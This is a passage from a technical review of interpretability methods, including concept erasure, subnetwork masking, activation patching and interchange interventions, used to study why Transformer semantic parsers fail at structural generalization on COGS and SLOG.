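The last two erasures had opposite effects, which is also evidence about how the network represents modifiers. If a single direction marked modified noun phrases in both positions, erasing it should have had much the same effect whichever position supplied the labels. The network must therefore represent modified subjects and modified direct objects at least partly differently, as the failure of Yao and Koller's probes on their original training split had suggested but not proved. However, modified subjects come early in a sentence and modified direct objects come late, so the second erasure may have removed information about position as well as about phrases. The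 gain could have come from removing either.

### Checks on the erasure

LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so Kumon and Yanaka looked for signs that syntactic information had survived in another form. They take the near-zero accuracy after the full erasures as evidence that the models encode linearly most of the syntax they use. This argument is reasonable for the full erasures but less helpful for the narrow ones, where much of the accuracy remained and surviving information may be one reason.

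They also trained a linear probe on the final encoder layer after each erasure. In almost every condition, it labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences. The highest figure was 9.7%, after they had erased all dependencies. This check is weaker than it sounds because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. A probe that was right about 70% of the words, with its errors scattered at random, would label a ten-word sentence correctly less than 3% of the time. Comparing the probe's accuracy per word with that of always guessing the most common label would show more clearly how much information was left.

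Finally, Kumon and Yanaka checked whether the erasure had damaged other information. They trained a linear classifier to translate a sentence's content words one by one from the encoder's vectors, a task that requires no syntax. They counted a sentence as correct only if the classifier translated every content word.

| Sentences with every content word translated (%) | No erasure | Constituency erased | Dependency erased |
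|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 90.1 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Subnetwork for subjects | 88.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

The words can still be identified from the encoder's vectors after erasure, so a general loss of information did not cause the collapse in accuracy, though erasing constituency did lower the subnetworks' scores by 4 to 7 points. Kumon and Yanaka ran this check only on translation models, and they report no random erasure of similar size for comparison. They also do not describe the errors that the erasures caused, such as whether the parser began to put the room in place of the girl.

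### Changes during training and a helpful hint

To find out when the two supposed solutions appeared, Kumon and Yanaka repeated the analysis on models saved at different points during the 500 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy rose quickly on ordinary sentences but slowly on sentences with modified indirect objects. In translation, the whole model improved only slightly on the latter, while the subnetworks kept improving until the end of training. This difference was much less noticeable in semantic parsing.

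Beyond epoch 200, the accuracy of the translation subnetworks was still rising without syntactic erasure but hardly changed with it. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the models learned the non-compositional solution early and the syntactic one gradually. The data fit this account, but each point on the curve needed a newly trained mask, so the later gains could also have occurred because a better-trained network contained more useful parts for the mask to combine.

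Kumon and Yanaka also made the task easier by adding training sentences in which relative clauses, such as *that slept*, modify direct and indirect objects, while prepositional phrases still modified only direct objects. The added sentences showed the model that an indirect object can have a modifier, and the whole model's accuracy on indirect objects with prepositional phrases improved by about 40% in both tasks. Most of the improvement disappeared when they erased information about those phrases, so the gain seems to have come from better use of syntax. Because this experiment involved no mask, it is the study's cleanest evidence that an ordinary Transformer can apply structural information to a position where that kind of modifier never occurred in training.

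### Whether the mask found a solution or built one

Kumon and Yanaka treat the subnetworks as solutions that the trained models already contained. But the masks were trained on sentences with modifiers in the new positions, which the models had never received, and choosing which weights to delete is a form of training. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks, and other work that used masks as an alternative to fine-tuning language models.

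To measure how much a mask can achieve without a trained model, they applied subnetwork probing to BERT and to two control copies, one with random encoder weights and one whose word vectors were random as well. In each case they also trained a classifier on top.

| Score of the best subnetwork | Trained BERT | Random encoder | Random encoder and word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
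| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The high part-of-speech scores in the middle column are unsurprising, because word vectors are often enough to identify parts of speech. Parsing is more informative. A masked random encoder reached 54.3, well below trained BERT but far from zero. Cao and colleagues rightly emphasize the gap between the two, which was larger with masking than with a standard probe with one hidden layer. Kumon and Yanaka cite this work as evidence that a mask learns little of the task itself, but they report no random-network control of their own.

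In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran stricter tests on a similar problem. They trained Transformers as language models to turn statements into questions. For example, *My walrus does move the dogs that do wait* becomes *Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?* Two rules fit the training examples. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results only when a clause modifies the subject, as in *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*.

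Their mask had 48 switches, one for each attention head, and they trained it on only 100 generalization examples. The resulting subnetwork scored 100% at a point in training when the whole model scored 30%, and also at an earlier point when the whole model scored 5%. They trained another mask on the same model to get the training examples right and the generalization examples wrong, and this gave a subnetwork that followed the first-auxiliary rule. The same procedures failed on networks with random weights.

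Ahuja and colleagues added a more demanding control than a random network, which contains no useful parts. They trained new models on data that included 10,000 examples inconsistent with the first-auxiliary rule, then searched for a subnetwork that followed that rule. None of 128 combinations of pruning settings produced one. When they added examples that fit only the first-auxiliary rule, the search for a subnetwork that followed the correct rule failed. A mask over attention heads could therefore find a rule only if all the training examples were consistent with it.

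This supports the idea that a network can contain a better solution than its outputs suggest, but it doesn't transfer directly to Kumon and Yanaka's study. Ahuja and colleagues' subnetworks each had to produce only one correct auxiliary, while the parser had to produce a complete logical form. Ahuja and colleagues also used a much more limited mask, whereas Kumon and Yanaka describe one with a separate value for every weight. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) avoided such masks because earlier research had shown that they can produce behaviour completely unlike the original model's. The risk is even greater in searches like the one in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, which retrain the weights between rounds of pruning.

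The 2026 paper of that name uses this procedure to look for compositional structure, so some of its subnetworks' abilities may come from the retraining.

In semantic parsing, masks trained with the same method reached 91.2% on indirect objects but only 12.4% on subjects, which shows that they could not build just any solution. But a mask might still easily extend a solution that already worked half the time, even if it could not create one from nothing. To help address this, researchers could run a control like that of Ahuja and colleagues, training a parser on modifiers in all positions and then training a mask to produce attraction errors. If the mask succeeded, high accuracy after masking would be poor evidence of what the original parser had learned.

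### What can survive a narrow erasure

The inference that the subnetwork for indirect objects is partly non-compositional depends on why it kept some of its accuracy after the erasure. One possible reason is that the sentences mix word orders. In *gave a hat to the girl in the room*, the modifier comes last, so the parser can identify the hat and the girl before it reaches the room. If most of the sentences it still parsed correctly had this order, it may have needed less information about phrase boundaries to parse them.

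The parser may also have had the same information in another form. Erasing the boundaries of *in the room* doesn't erase the word *in*, and the vectors still identified content words well in the word-translation check. A later layer could use a nearby preposition to recompute that *room* belongs to a modifier. Scrubbing each layer limits such recovery, but a layer can compute the information with its attention heads and use it in its feed-forward part before the next erasure.

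A parser that did this would resemble the flat program that solves COGS by skipping nouns after prepositions. It would be non-compositional by Kumon and Yanaka's definition, because it never builds a phrase out of smaller phrases. But it would still assign the roles correctly, by the same rule in every position. Their result therefore doesn't show that the accuracy that remained after erasure came from a shortcut that would fail on other sentences.

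### Separate solutions or a shared core

Kumon and Yanaka describe the syntactic and non-syntactic solutions as if they were separate. Ahuja and colleagues likewise found that subnetworks for the two question rules coexisted through most of training. But in models with one attention head per layer, Ahuja and colleagues could usually extract neither subnetwork, even though the whole models averaged about 70% on the generalization set. So a model can evidently generalize without containing a part that generalizes by itself.

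Bhaskar and colleagues found a more intertwined arrangement in BERT after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained masks to reproduce the model's predictions, so the training did not directly reward the masks for improving on the model. Twelve subnetworks, each with half of the model's components removed, came within 3 points of its accuracy on ordinary examples, but their scores on one type of generalization test ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

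All of these subnetworks, and sparser ones that failed to generalize at all, shared nine attention heads, called the "heuristic core". Several of these heads mainly linked words that occurred in both sentences, which supports the shortcut of predicting that one sentence follows from the other when they share most of their words. Although the core supports this shortcut, switching off three of its heads lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 3.6% on pairs such as *The doctor advised the president* and *The president advised the doctor*, and from 73.5% to 11.1% on pairs with modified subjects. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only 2.9 points. The heads that generalized had been using the output of the heads that computed the shortcut.

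The same could be true of Kumon and Yanaka's parsers. A simple mechanism learned early, with syntactic corrections added later, would produce their training timeline as well as two separate solutions would. Removing the weights that early-training and late-training subnetworks share would help distinguish the two accounts. *Compositional Cores*, an extended abstract by Hu, Shi and Linzen at *The 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2024), also studies this topic, and its subtitle refers to attention patterns that persist in subnetworks that generalize compositionally.

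### How far the decoder is at fault

These experiments narrow Yao and Koller's claim that the decoder cannot use the encoder's structural information in new arrangements. Kumon and Yanaka's parser got more than half of the modified indirect objects right before they erased syntactic information, and did much worse afterward. Their labels apply to the input words, so they presumably erased the information from the encoder's vectors. If so, the decoder had been using the encoder's syntactic information on sentences of a kind absent from its training data.

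For prepositional phrases that modify subjects, the whole parser's accuracy was too low for erasure to reduce, so the evidence comes entirely from subnetworks. Erasing information about modified direct objects from the encoder's vectors raised the subnetworks' accuracy without changing their weights. Some of the failure therefore came from information that the encoder supplied and the rest of the network misapplied, which makes it hard to attribute the failure to the decoder alone.

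The masks cannot show whether the failure lies in the encoder or the decoder, because Kumon and Yanaka removed weights from both together. Masking only the decoder would be more informative. If that raised accuracy on modified subjects as much as masking both, the encoder's original vectors would have been good enough, and the problem would be how the decoder used them.

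## Testing use by swapping activations between sentences

Kumon and Yanaka could not tell from their masks whether attraction errors arise in the encoder or the decoder, and erasure can leave a noun's representation in a neutral state that no sentence produces. Copying part of a model's state from one sentence to another can reduce both problems, because researchers choose where to insert the copied part and it comes from a real sentence.

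### Copying a state

The general procedure is called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a source sentence and save one internal state, such as the encoder's final vector for one word.
2. Run the model on a base sentence, but replace the corresponding state with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and compare the output with the normal output for the base sentence.

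If copying an activation from one sentence to another changes the output, later parts of the model must be using something in that activation. The two sentences should be as similar as possible. *How to Think About Activation Patching* describes a model as a mass of circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Two sentences that differ in one respect leave most of these circuits in the same state, so a change in the output has fewer possible causes.

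An interchange intervention uses a swap of this kind to test whether a model follows a hypothesized algorithm. Researchers make the same swap in the algorithm to predict the model's output, then check whether the two outputs agree. Constituent surgery also involved predicting outputs, but the researchers built the new encoding from a fitted formula instead of copying it from another input.

### When a network matches an algorithm

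Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the intervention for any model M and any internal variable V:

```
IntInv(M, base, source, V)  =  output of M on the base input,
                               with V fixed at its value on the source input
```

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if swapping a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as swapping the matching part of the network. The researchers must first propose an alignment Π, which specifies the part of the network that corresponds to each variable. The condition must then hold for every pair of inputs:

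```
IntInv(algorithm, base, source, V)  =  IntInv(network, base, source, Π(V))
```

Interchange accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the two sides agree. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1:

```
h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂
h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂          answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1
```

The network is right on all four inputs, since only (1, 1) gives a sum above 1, at 1.05. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ in separate variables, which the alignment matches with h₁ and h₂. If we copy the first variable from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1), the algorithm has a 1 in both variables and outputs "true". The same swap in the network gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it outputs "false".

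There are 32 possible swaps, 16 for each variable, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's on six. Its interchange accuracy is therefore 81.25%, although its ordinary accuracy is 100%. Even 81.25% overstates how well the network matches the algorithm, because most of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The algorithm's answer changes in only eight of the 32, and the network gets four of those right. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by concentrating on pairs where the intervention changes the output.

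### Searching for the part to swap

A word's vector contains more than one piece of information. Copying the whole vector for *table* could transfer the noun's identity and position along with any mark that it belongs to a prepositional phrase. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes a version of the interchange intervention for variables that are spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search finds such a variable by learning a rotation R of the vector space. It rotates both vectors, copies the first k coordinates from the source, keeps the rest from the base and rotates the result back:

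```
new vector  =  Rᵀ [ first k coordinates of R·source ; remaining coordinates of R·base ]
```

Training adjusts R until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. If k is 1, the search only has to find one direction a, with length 1:

```
new vector  =  base + (source·a − base·a) a
```

Suppose the base vector is (2, 1), the source vector is (1, 8) and the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base has a value of 2 along this direction and the source has a value of 7, so the new vector is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). It has the source's value of 7 along the learned direction and keeps the base's component at right angles to it.

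### A test for the burning table

Swapping one vector could help show whether a parser makes attraction errors because its decoder takes the noun nearest the verb or because its encoder marks modifiers differently before and after the verb.

The obvious pair would be *The cake on the table burned* and *Noah saw the cake on the table*, but *table* is word 4 in one sentence and word 6 in the other. A decoder that copies numbers from positions might write 6 for reasons unrelated to prepositional phrases. The filler words in ReCOGS_pos solve this problem:

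```
base:     um um um the cake on the table burned
source:   the girl saw the cake on the table
```

In both sentences, the phrase *the cake on the table* now occupies words 3 to 7, and the cake is the theme. Training sentences can have a modified noun at word 4, so the pair also avoids the unfamiliar low position numbers that *ReCOGS* identified as an obstacle.

The researchers would choose a parser that makes the attraction error on the base sentence, writing `theme(8, 7)` instead of `theme(8, 4)`. They would replace the final encoder vector for *table* with its vector from the source sentence. To keep earlier mistakes from affecting the result, they would supply the correct logical form up to `theme(8,` and compare the probabilities of 4 and 7 as the next symbol. As a control, they would instead copy the vector of a noun that is in the same position but is a plain object, as in *um um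 um the girl saw the table*.

| What the decoder does | Answer with *table* from the modifier | Answer with a plain object |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the noun nearest the verb | 7 | 7 |
| Subtracts one from the verb's number | 7 | 7 |
| Skips nouns with the mark for modifiers after a verb | 4 | 7 |
| Skips any noun encoded as following a verb | 4 | 4 |

(A real test would need a noun other than *table*, which never occurs as a plain object in COGS.)

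An answer of 4 in the first column and 7 in the second would be good evidence for separate codes. A 7 in both columns would be less informative, because the decoder might not use the mark, or the encoder might already have linked *burned* to *table* in the verb's vector. Copying the vectors for all five words of the phrase would broaden the test but leave the verb's vector unchanged.

### Why valid pairs are hard to build

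Testing the verb's vector would require a source sentence in which the parser has correctly linked a verb to a noun separated from it by a modifier, but the parser usually gets such sentences wrong. Of SLOG's 1,000 sentences with modified subjects, T5 parses about eight correctly (0.8%). LLaMA parses about 289 correctly (28.9%), but these may be sentences in which a particular verb or noun made the correct link easy to guess.

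Interchange accuracy is also hard to interpret when the parser fails. If the parser is wrong on the base sentence before any swap, it will probably disagree with a correct algorithm after the swap too, wherever the defect lies. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the swaps against the faulty rule they suspect the parser follows. A parser that takes the nearest noun should agree with a nearest-noun algorithm on both its correct and incorrect outputs.

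A construction with intermediate accuracy would also help. In Kumon and Yanaka's erasure study, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers* (2025), the parser got 55.3% of sentences with modified indirect objects right, which leaves thousands of successes and failures to pair. The paired sentences would still need to match in words and positions.

No published study seems to have swapped activations in a parser that fails on COGS or SLOG. Most existing experiments use models that succeed, so they show how composition can work but only occasionally why it fails.

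### Changing a noun's role

Some studies edit a state directly instead of copying it. In 2021, Tucker and others changed BERT's vectors until a syntactic probe recovered a different parse from them, and found signs that some BERT-based models used this syntactic information in their predictions.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to sentences with two possible continuations. In *While the girl read the book*, the book may be what she read or the subject of a new clause, as in *While the girl read the book fell*. The study identified features inside a language model that detect subjects and others that detect objects. To favour the reading in which the last noun is a subject, it set the subject features to a high value and the object features to zero at that noun, and also adjusted features that detect the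 end of a clause.

In another type of sentence, the study did the reverse, making the model prefer the reading with an object. Changing the same number of random features did not have this effect. The model's preference therefore depended on these features, which a probe for subjects and objects could not have shown. However, the study changed several groups of features together, so the result does not show how much the noun's role contributed.

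### A circuit that recombines symbols

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced composition through a whole model. Their Transformer has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, with eight attention heads in each layer. Every input defines a few symbols and then poses a question about them:

```
definitions:   A = red     B = blue     D = pink     B S D = pink blue pink
question:      A S B
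answer:        blue red blue
```

The example for S shows that it outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. After training on 10,000 such inputs, the model got 94% of 2,000 new ones right. Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible. They switched off all encoder heads but one and measured how well the decoder's main output head still attended to the correct colour. The circuit they found works in three steps:

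1. Some heads convert *pink blue pink* into places: third symbol, first symbol, third symbol.
2. Others give *red* and *blue* the places of A and B in the question, which are first and third.
3. The output head goes through the list of places and copies the colour that has each one.

If this account is right, swapping the places of A and B should swap the colours. Tang and colleagues swapped the position codes of the two symbols where they enter the second step, while keeping the list of places fixed. When the answer required the first symbol, the output head's attention moved from red to blue. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the positions did not reproduce the systematic shift. The drop is modest because other heads do similar work, so the swap altered only part of the information that reached the output. Switching off any single head had little effect for the same reason.

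Linear probes could not identify the function S from the model's states. A researcher who relied on probing might have concluded that the model had not represented S, although it applied S correctly by passing positions and colours through the circuit.

Moving the function symbol to the front, as in *S A B*, reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model always treats the second symbol as the function. In COGS terms, it generalizes to new symbols in a familiar arrangement but not to a new arrangement. A second model, with three layers and functions of up to five arguments, had a similar circuit and 96% accuracy.

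*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a small model that did cope with new positions. It solved sums modulo 59, such as *b + 19* after reading *b = 17*. Two of the 12 variables never came first in a training sum, yet the model was 99.6% accurate on test sums where they did. It was also 99.4% accurate on pairs of numbers that Exoo and colleagues had withheld from training in every form.

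One attention layer connects each variable to its number, another collects the two numbers, and a final feed-forward layer adds them. The model uses this same final layer whether the sum contains variables or plain numbers, which explains its success well. But the task is easier than semantic parsing in one important way, because the model can ignore the order of the items when *b + 19* equals *19 + b*. A semantic parser has to distinguish *John loves Mary* from *Mary loves John*.

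### Gaps and distant subjects

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used patching on natural-looking English. They studied filler-gap dependencies, in which a phrase such as *who* fills an empty place later in the sentence:

```
The man knows who the teacher liked ...      next: a full stop
The man knows that the teacher liked ...     next: her
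```

In the first sentence, *who* is already the object of *liked*, so another object would be ungrammatical. Kumon and Yanaka copied the output of one component at a time from one sentence to the other and measured the change in the next word. For a base sentence b, a source sentence s and their expected next words y_b and y_s, the score is:

```
log [  p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b)   ×   p_swap(y_s | b, s) / p_swap(y_b | b, s)  ]
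```

For example, the full stop might have a probability of 0.6 and *her* a probability of 0.1. If the swap exchanges these values, the score is log(6 × 6), or about 3.6. If the swap has no effect, the score is log(6 × 1/6), which is zero.

Across seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts (*It was the man that the boss scared*), the scores were high in the same places. In the language model Pythia 1B, three attention heads in the middle layers stood out. However, for words like *any* and *ever*, which need a negation or a similar trigger earlier in the sentence, the important components varied between the eight constructions tested. A model therefore does not necessarily have one mechanism for everything that linguists group together.

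Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Amplifying the heads improved or maintained accuracy on filler-gap sentences. It also improved accuracy on subject-verb agreement, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb.

Of these results, this one is the closest to the burning table example. The heads seem to help connect a verb to its real subject when a distracting noun comes between them. A parser that makes attraction errors might lack such heads, or it might have them but fail to use their output to identify subjects. But Pythia learned from ordinary text, where modified subjects are common, so its heads are weak evidence of what a model can learn from COGS.

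The frequency of a construction affected how quickly the mechanism developed. Embedded questions like the one above are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts (*Who the dancer is listening to is ...*) in a standard English corpus. Scores for embedded questions had roughly reached their final level by training step 4,000, but scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their own final level at step 10,000. The model eventually relied on the same heads for both constructions.

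The evidence on model size is mixed. Kumon and Yanaka found a shared mechanism in every model they tested, up to 12 billion parameters. Kimura, Oseki and Sugawara, in *言語モデルにおける統語的長距離依存関係の内部操作*, patched four types of long-distance dependency and found that small models used a common operation for all four, while larger models increasingly handled them separately. The two studies covered different sets of dependencies, which may explain the disagreement.

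### Combining circuits

If a model composes operations from reusable parts, researchers should be able to find the parts and combine them. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) tried this with a Transformer trained on ten string operations. Given A B C, *repeat* produces A B C A B C, *reverse* produces C B A, and *echo* repeats only the last symbol, giving A B C C.

To find the circuit for each operation, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask that kept as few activations as possible and replaced the others with their average values. The smallest circuit, for copying a string, kept 13% of the activations, and the largest kept 39%. They had first checked the method on small networks compiled from RASP programs, where it recovered every neuron in the circuit.

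| Accuracy (%) | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for *repeat* | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 |
| Circuit for *reverse* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Both circuits together | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 |

The combined circuit can echo a string, although neither part can do so alone. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity, but it does not show that the model itself builds *echo* out of *repeat* and *reverse*. The full model had already learned to echo, and the combined circuit may have kept enough of the model to preserve that ability. The combined circuit also lost most of its ability to reverse strings, which is hard to explain if the parts are independent modules. The averages that replace the missing activations come from the *repeat* task and could also influence the result.

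Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that composition can require its own components. Their models predicted steps in short logical proofs that used one or several rules. The circuits for several-rule proofs contained components absent from the corresponding one-rule circuits. In a model with mostly zero weights, removing these components reduced accuracy on several-rule proofs but largely preserved it on one-rule proofs. Similarly, a parser might handle verbs and modifiers well but lack the components that combine them in a new position.

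Sheng and Fu also warn that the circuit researchers find depends on how they extract it. Two models appeared to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A claim that two parsers have the same circuit, or that a failing parser lacks one, should therefore hold across different extraction choices.

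### Training a network to pass the test

Geiger and colleagues turned interchange interventions into a training method. They swap states and adjust the network until its output matches the algorithm's. In the small network for "x₁ and x₂", one such update raised interchange accuracy from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of the network's answers when no states were swapped.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on ReaSCAN, in which a model reads a command and a map of a grid, then writes the actions needed to reach the right object. The algorithm identifies the object's size, colour and shape, and works out how far away it is in each direction. They assigned a fixed part of the network to each of these variables. For comparison, they used multi-task training, in which classifiers learn to predict the variables from the same parts of the network.

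| Correct action sequences (%) | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New directions | Greater lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task training | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange training | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

The results for size fit the distinction between information a probe can decode and information a model uses. Training the network to make size decodable did not help it with new combinations, whereas training it to act on swapped size information raised accuracy by 24 points. For colour, both methods helped about equally. Neither method came close to solving the tests with new directions or greater lengths, which require new kinds of output sequence.

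A vision task provides a rare measurement of interchange accuracy in a network that fails to generalize. Each input has four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Certain digits never appear in certain positions in the training data. A standard network scored 99.1% on the training examples and 0% on the test examples. Its interchange accuracy was 88.8% on training inputs but only 20.6% on test inputs. The network had learned something close to the intended algorithm for familiar inputs, but that algorithm did not carry over to the test inputs.

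Interchange training raised test accuracy to 93.9% when Geiger and colleagues allowed swaps between different places in the image. Without those swaps, accuracy was 0.1%. The swaps can insert the state for a digit into a place where that digit never occurs in training, so the later layers are trained on the missing combinations. The gain therefore comes partly from richer training, even though the images don't change. For a semantic parser, the equivalent would be to copy the states for a modified object into a subject's position during training.

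A model can also reach high accuracy without using the proposed algorithm. On a task of judging the logical relation between two sentences, BERT reached perfect accuracy after training on additional examples, but its interchange accuracy was very low. This result rules out the algorithm only at the locations Geiger and colleagues tested, so BERT could have computed the same variable elsewhere.

### Swaps that activate dormant pathways

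In 2023, Makelov and others objected that swapping part of a vector can produce the predicted output through a route the model never normally uses. A noun's vector with two features, p and q, shows how. Let p be 1 for nouns inside a prepositional phrase and −1 for other nouns, and suppose that the decoder ignores p. Let q be 0 for every noun in every real sentence, and suppose that the decoder would skip any noun with a positive q. An alignment search might find the diagonal direction a = (1, 1)/√2:

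```
base (outside a phrase):     (−1, 0)
source (inside a phrase):    ( 1, 0)
swap along a:                (−1, 0) + (1, 1)  =  (0, 1)
```

The new vector has a positive q, so the decoder skips the noun, as the hypothesis predicts. But q never varies on its own. The swap has turned a difference in p, which the decoder ignores, into a difference in q, which it uses. Copying the whole vector would reveal the problem, because the result would be (1, 0) and the decoder's output would not change.

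Wu and others replied in 2024 that even sound explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases Makelov and others reported resulted from how they trained and evaluated the search. Wu and others argued that a learned direction can usually be divided into a component that affects the next layer and one that does not, so finding such a division does not discredit the direction. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the example shows that a successful swap can mislead, so comparing partial swaps with swaps of the whole vector is still worthwhile.

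An alignment search can also overfit its training examples. Kumon and Yanaka compared patching with a one-dimensional alignment search trained on 200 examples for each construction. With new words and sentence templates, the search's results changed considerably, while patching's results stayed much the same. Patching has no parameters to fit, which gives it an advantage on small datasets. An alignment search for the burning table would need to be tested on verbs, nouns and sentence patterns absent from its training pairs.

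### Combinations that no input produces

Even when each activation comes from a real input, a swap can create a combination that no input produces. In the network for "x₁ and x₂", the swap produced h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.50, which none of the four inputs gives. Similarly, after a swap of the vector for *table*, the vectors for *cake* and *burned* still reflect the original sentence. If the decoder then produces a strange output, this mismatch could be the cause.

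Some mismatch is unavoidable, since the method changes one part of a state and keeps the rest. Researchers can limit it by choosing similar sentences and checking that other parts of the output stay correct. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also restricts its edits to projections, partly so that researchers can compare the size of these edits with the changes that ordinary swaps cause.

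### Alignments that can match anything

A successful swap is also weaker evidence if the search for an alignment has too much freedom. A rotation only changes the axes along which researchers divide up a vector, but Sutter et al. (2025) argued that if the alignment can be any nonlinear function, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

The reason resembles the problem of a probe that learns the task by itself. Suppose an encoder gives every sentence a different vector. An unrestricted alignment could identify the sentence from its vector, look up the noun that the algorithm would choose, and change that choice as the swap requires. It could then return whichever vector makes the decoder write the desired answer. Because the alignment would do all the parsing, interchange accuracy would be perfect even if the encoder had never distinguished the head noun from its modifier.

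Limiting the search to rotations or single directions prevents this but may be too strict, since a network could encode a variable in a form that no rotation separates. Researchers face the same choice with probes, and some of the same checks apply. They can test an alignment on held-out constructions, run the same search on an untrained network, and try to align the parser with an algorithm it clearly does not follow. If a parser that outputs `theme(8, 7)` matches the correct algorithm as well as the nearest-noun rule, the alignment is too flexible to explain the error.

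## Changing the training data to test the explanation

An alignment search might show that a parser encodes modified subjects and modified objects differently, but not why. Transformers might tend to develop separate codes, or COGS might contain too little evidence for any learner to develop a shared one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the training sentences while keeping the architecture fixed. If the parser then handles prepositional phrases in subjects, even though the new training set still contains no such subjects, the architecture was capable of it. If it fails with every reasonable training set, the architecture is the more likely cause.

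### When the training data settle the answer

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formally defined a fair training set in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a task as a tree of functions, each of which takes values from the branches below and passes a new value up. Their baseline learner is a lookup table. In training, it receives the correct value at every node and memorizes each function's output for each input. A training set is fair if this learner then gets the whole task right.

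Their example uses simple logic, in which T and F mean true and false, ¬ reverses a value, ε leaves it unchanged, and ⇒ ("if … then") gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F.

```
training:   T ⇒ εF  is F     T ⇒ ¬F  is T     F ⇒ ¬T  is T     F ⇒ εT  is T

test:       T ⇒ ¬T
            ¬T is F          known from F ⇒ ¬T
            T ⇒ F is F       known from T ⇒ εF
```

T ⇒ ¬T does not appear in the training data, but the learner can look up both steps. In the same way, four training sentences determine the other four. If ¬T never occurred in training, the table would have no entry for it, so the data would not determine the answer.

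In COGS, one function combines a subject with the rest of the sentence. All simple noun phrases give it the same kind of input, so putting *hedgehog* in a new role is fair. But *the cake on the table* has a logical form with three terms instead of one, and during training the function never receives such an input from a subject. On this reading, the modified-subject task is unfair, and Moisio and colleagues point out that the same applies to the two nesting tasks in COGS.

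But whether the training set is fair depends on what each node passes up. If a noun phrase passes up only the variable for the cake and stores the other terms separately, the function for subjects receives a familiar input, and the same training set becomes fair. The AM-Parser does something similar when it inserts only the root of a phrase into a verb's open slot. The logic example is likewise fair only if ¬T passes up a truth value and not the expression itself.

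A fair training set, one with enough evidence to learn the intended generalization, does not guarantee success either. Geiger and colleagues built fair datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and standard LSTMs and tree-structured networks still failed to generalize. Only models designed for the task did well, and even they made mistakes. Since the training data contained enough evidence, the failures must have come from the architectures or how they learned. Geiger and colleagues did not test Transformers.

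### The dispute over modified subjects

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts treat this kind of fairness as a requirement. They call the difference between lexical and structural generalization fundamental and argue that the modified-subject task is not well posed. In their experiments, removing what a test word had in common with other words of its class made lexical generalization harder, and adding some of the test sentences to the training data made the structural task easier. They also found that pretrained language models, whose training data included modified subjects but not the COGS test sentences, had no trouble with modified subjects. That cannot be true of every pretrained model, since BART and T5 both scored 0% on them.

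Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural tests in COGS are harder than the lexical ones. They also note that the 2019 definition is ambiguous, because it describes a property as sufficient for fairness but then as a minimal requirement. If the property is only sufficient, a task could lack it and still be fair.

The first of Jabbar and colleagues' results arguably counts against a fundamental difference, because it shows that lexical generalization also depends on how much the training data reveal about a category. The analysis by Maeda and colleagues supports this. The COGS training data cover none of the test sentences that move a noun to a new role, as with *hedgehog*, unless the learner treats agents, themes and recipients as one category. With that simplification, coverage is at least 99.8% for all seven types of these sentences. The same simplification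 raised coverage of modified subjects to 92.0%, so both tests require the learner to ignore much the same distinction. Coverage of nested modifiers is only 22.0% even with the simplification.

### More kinds of noun phrase

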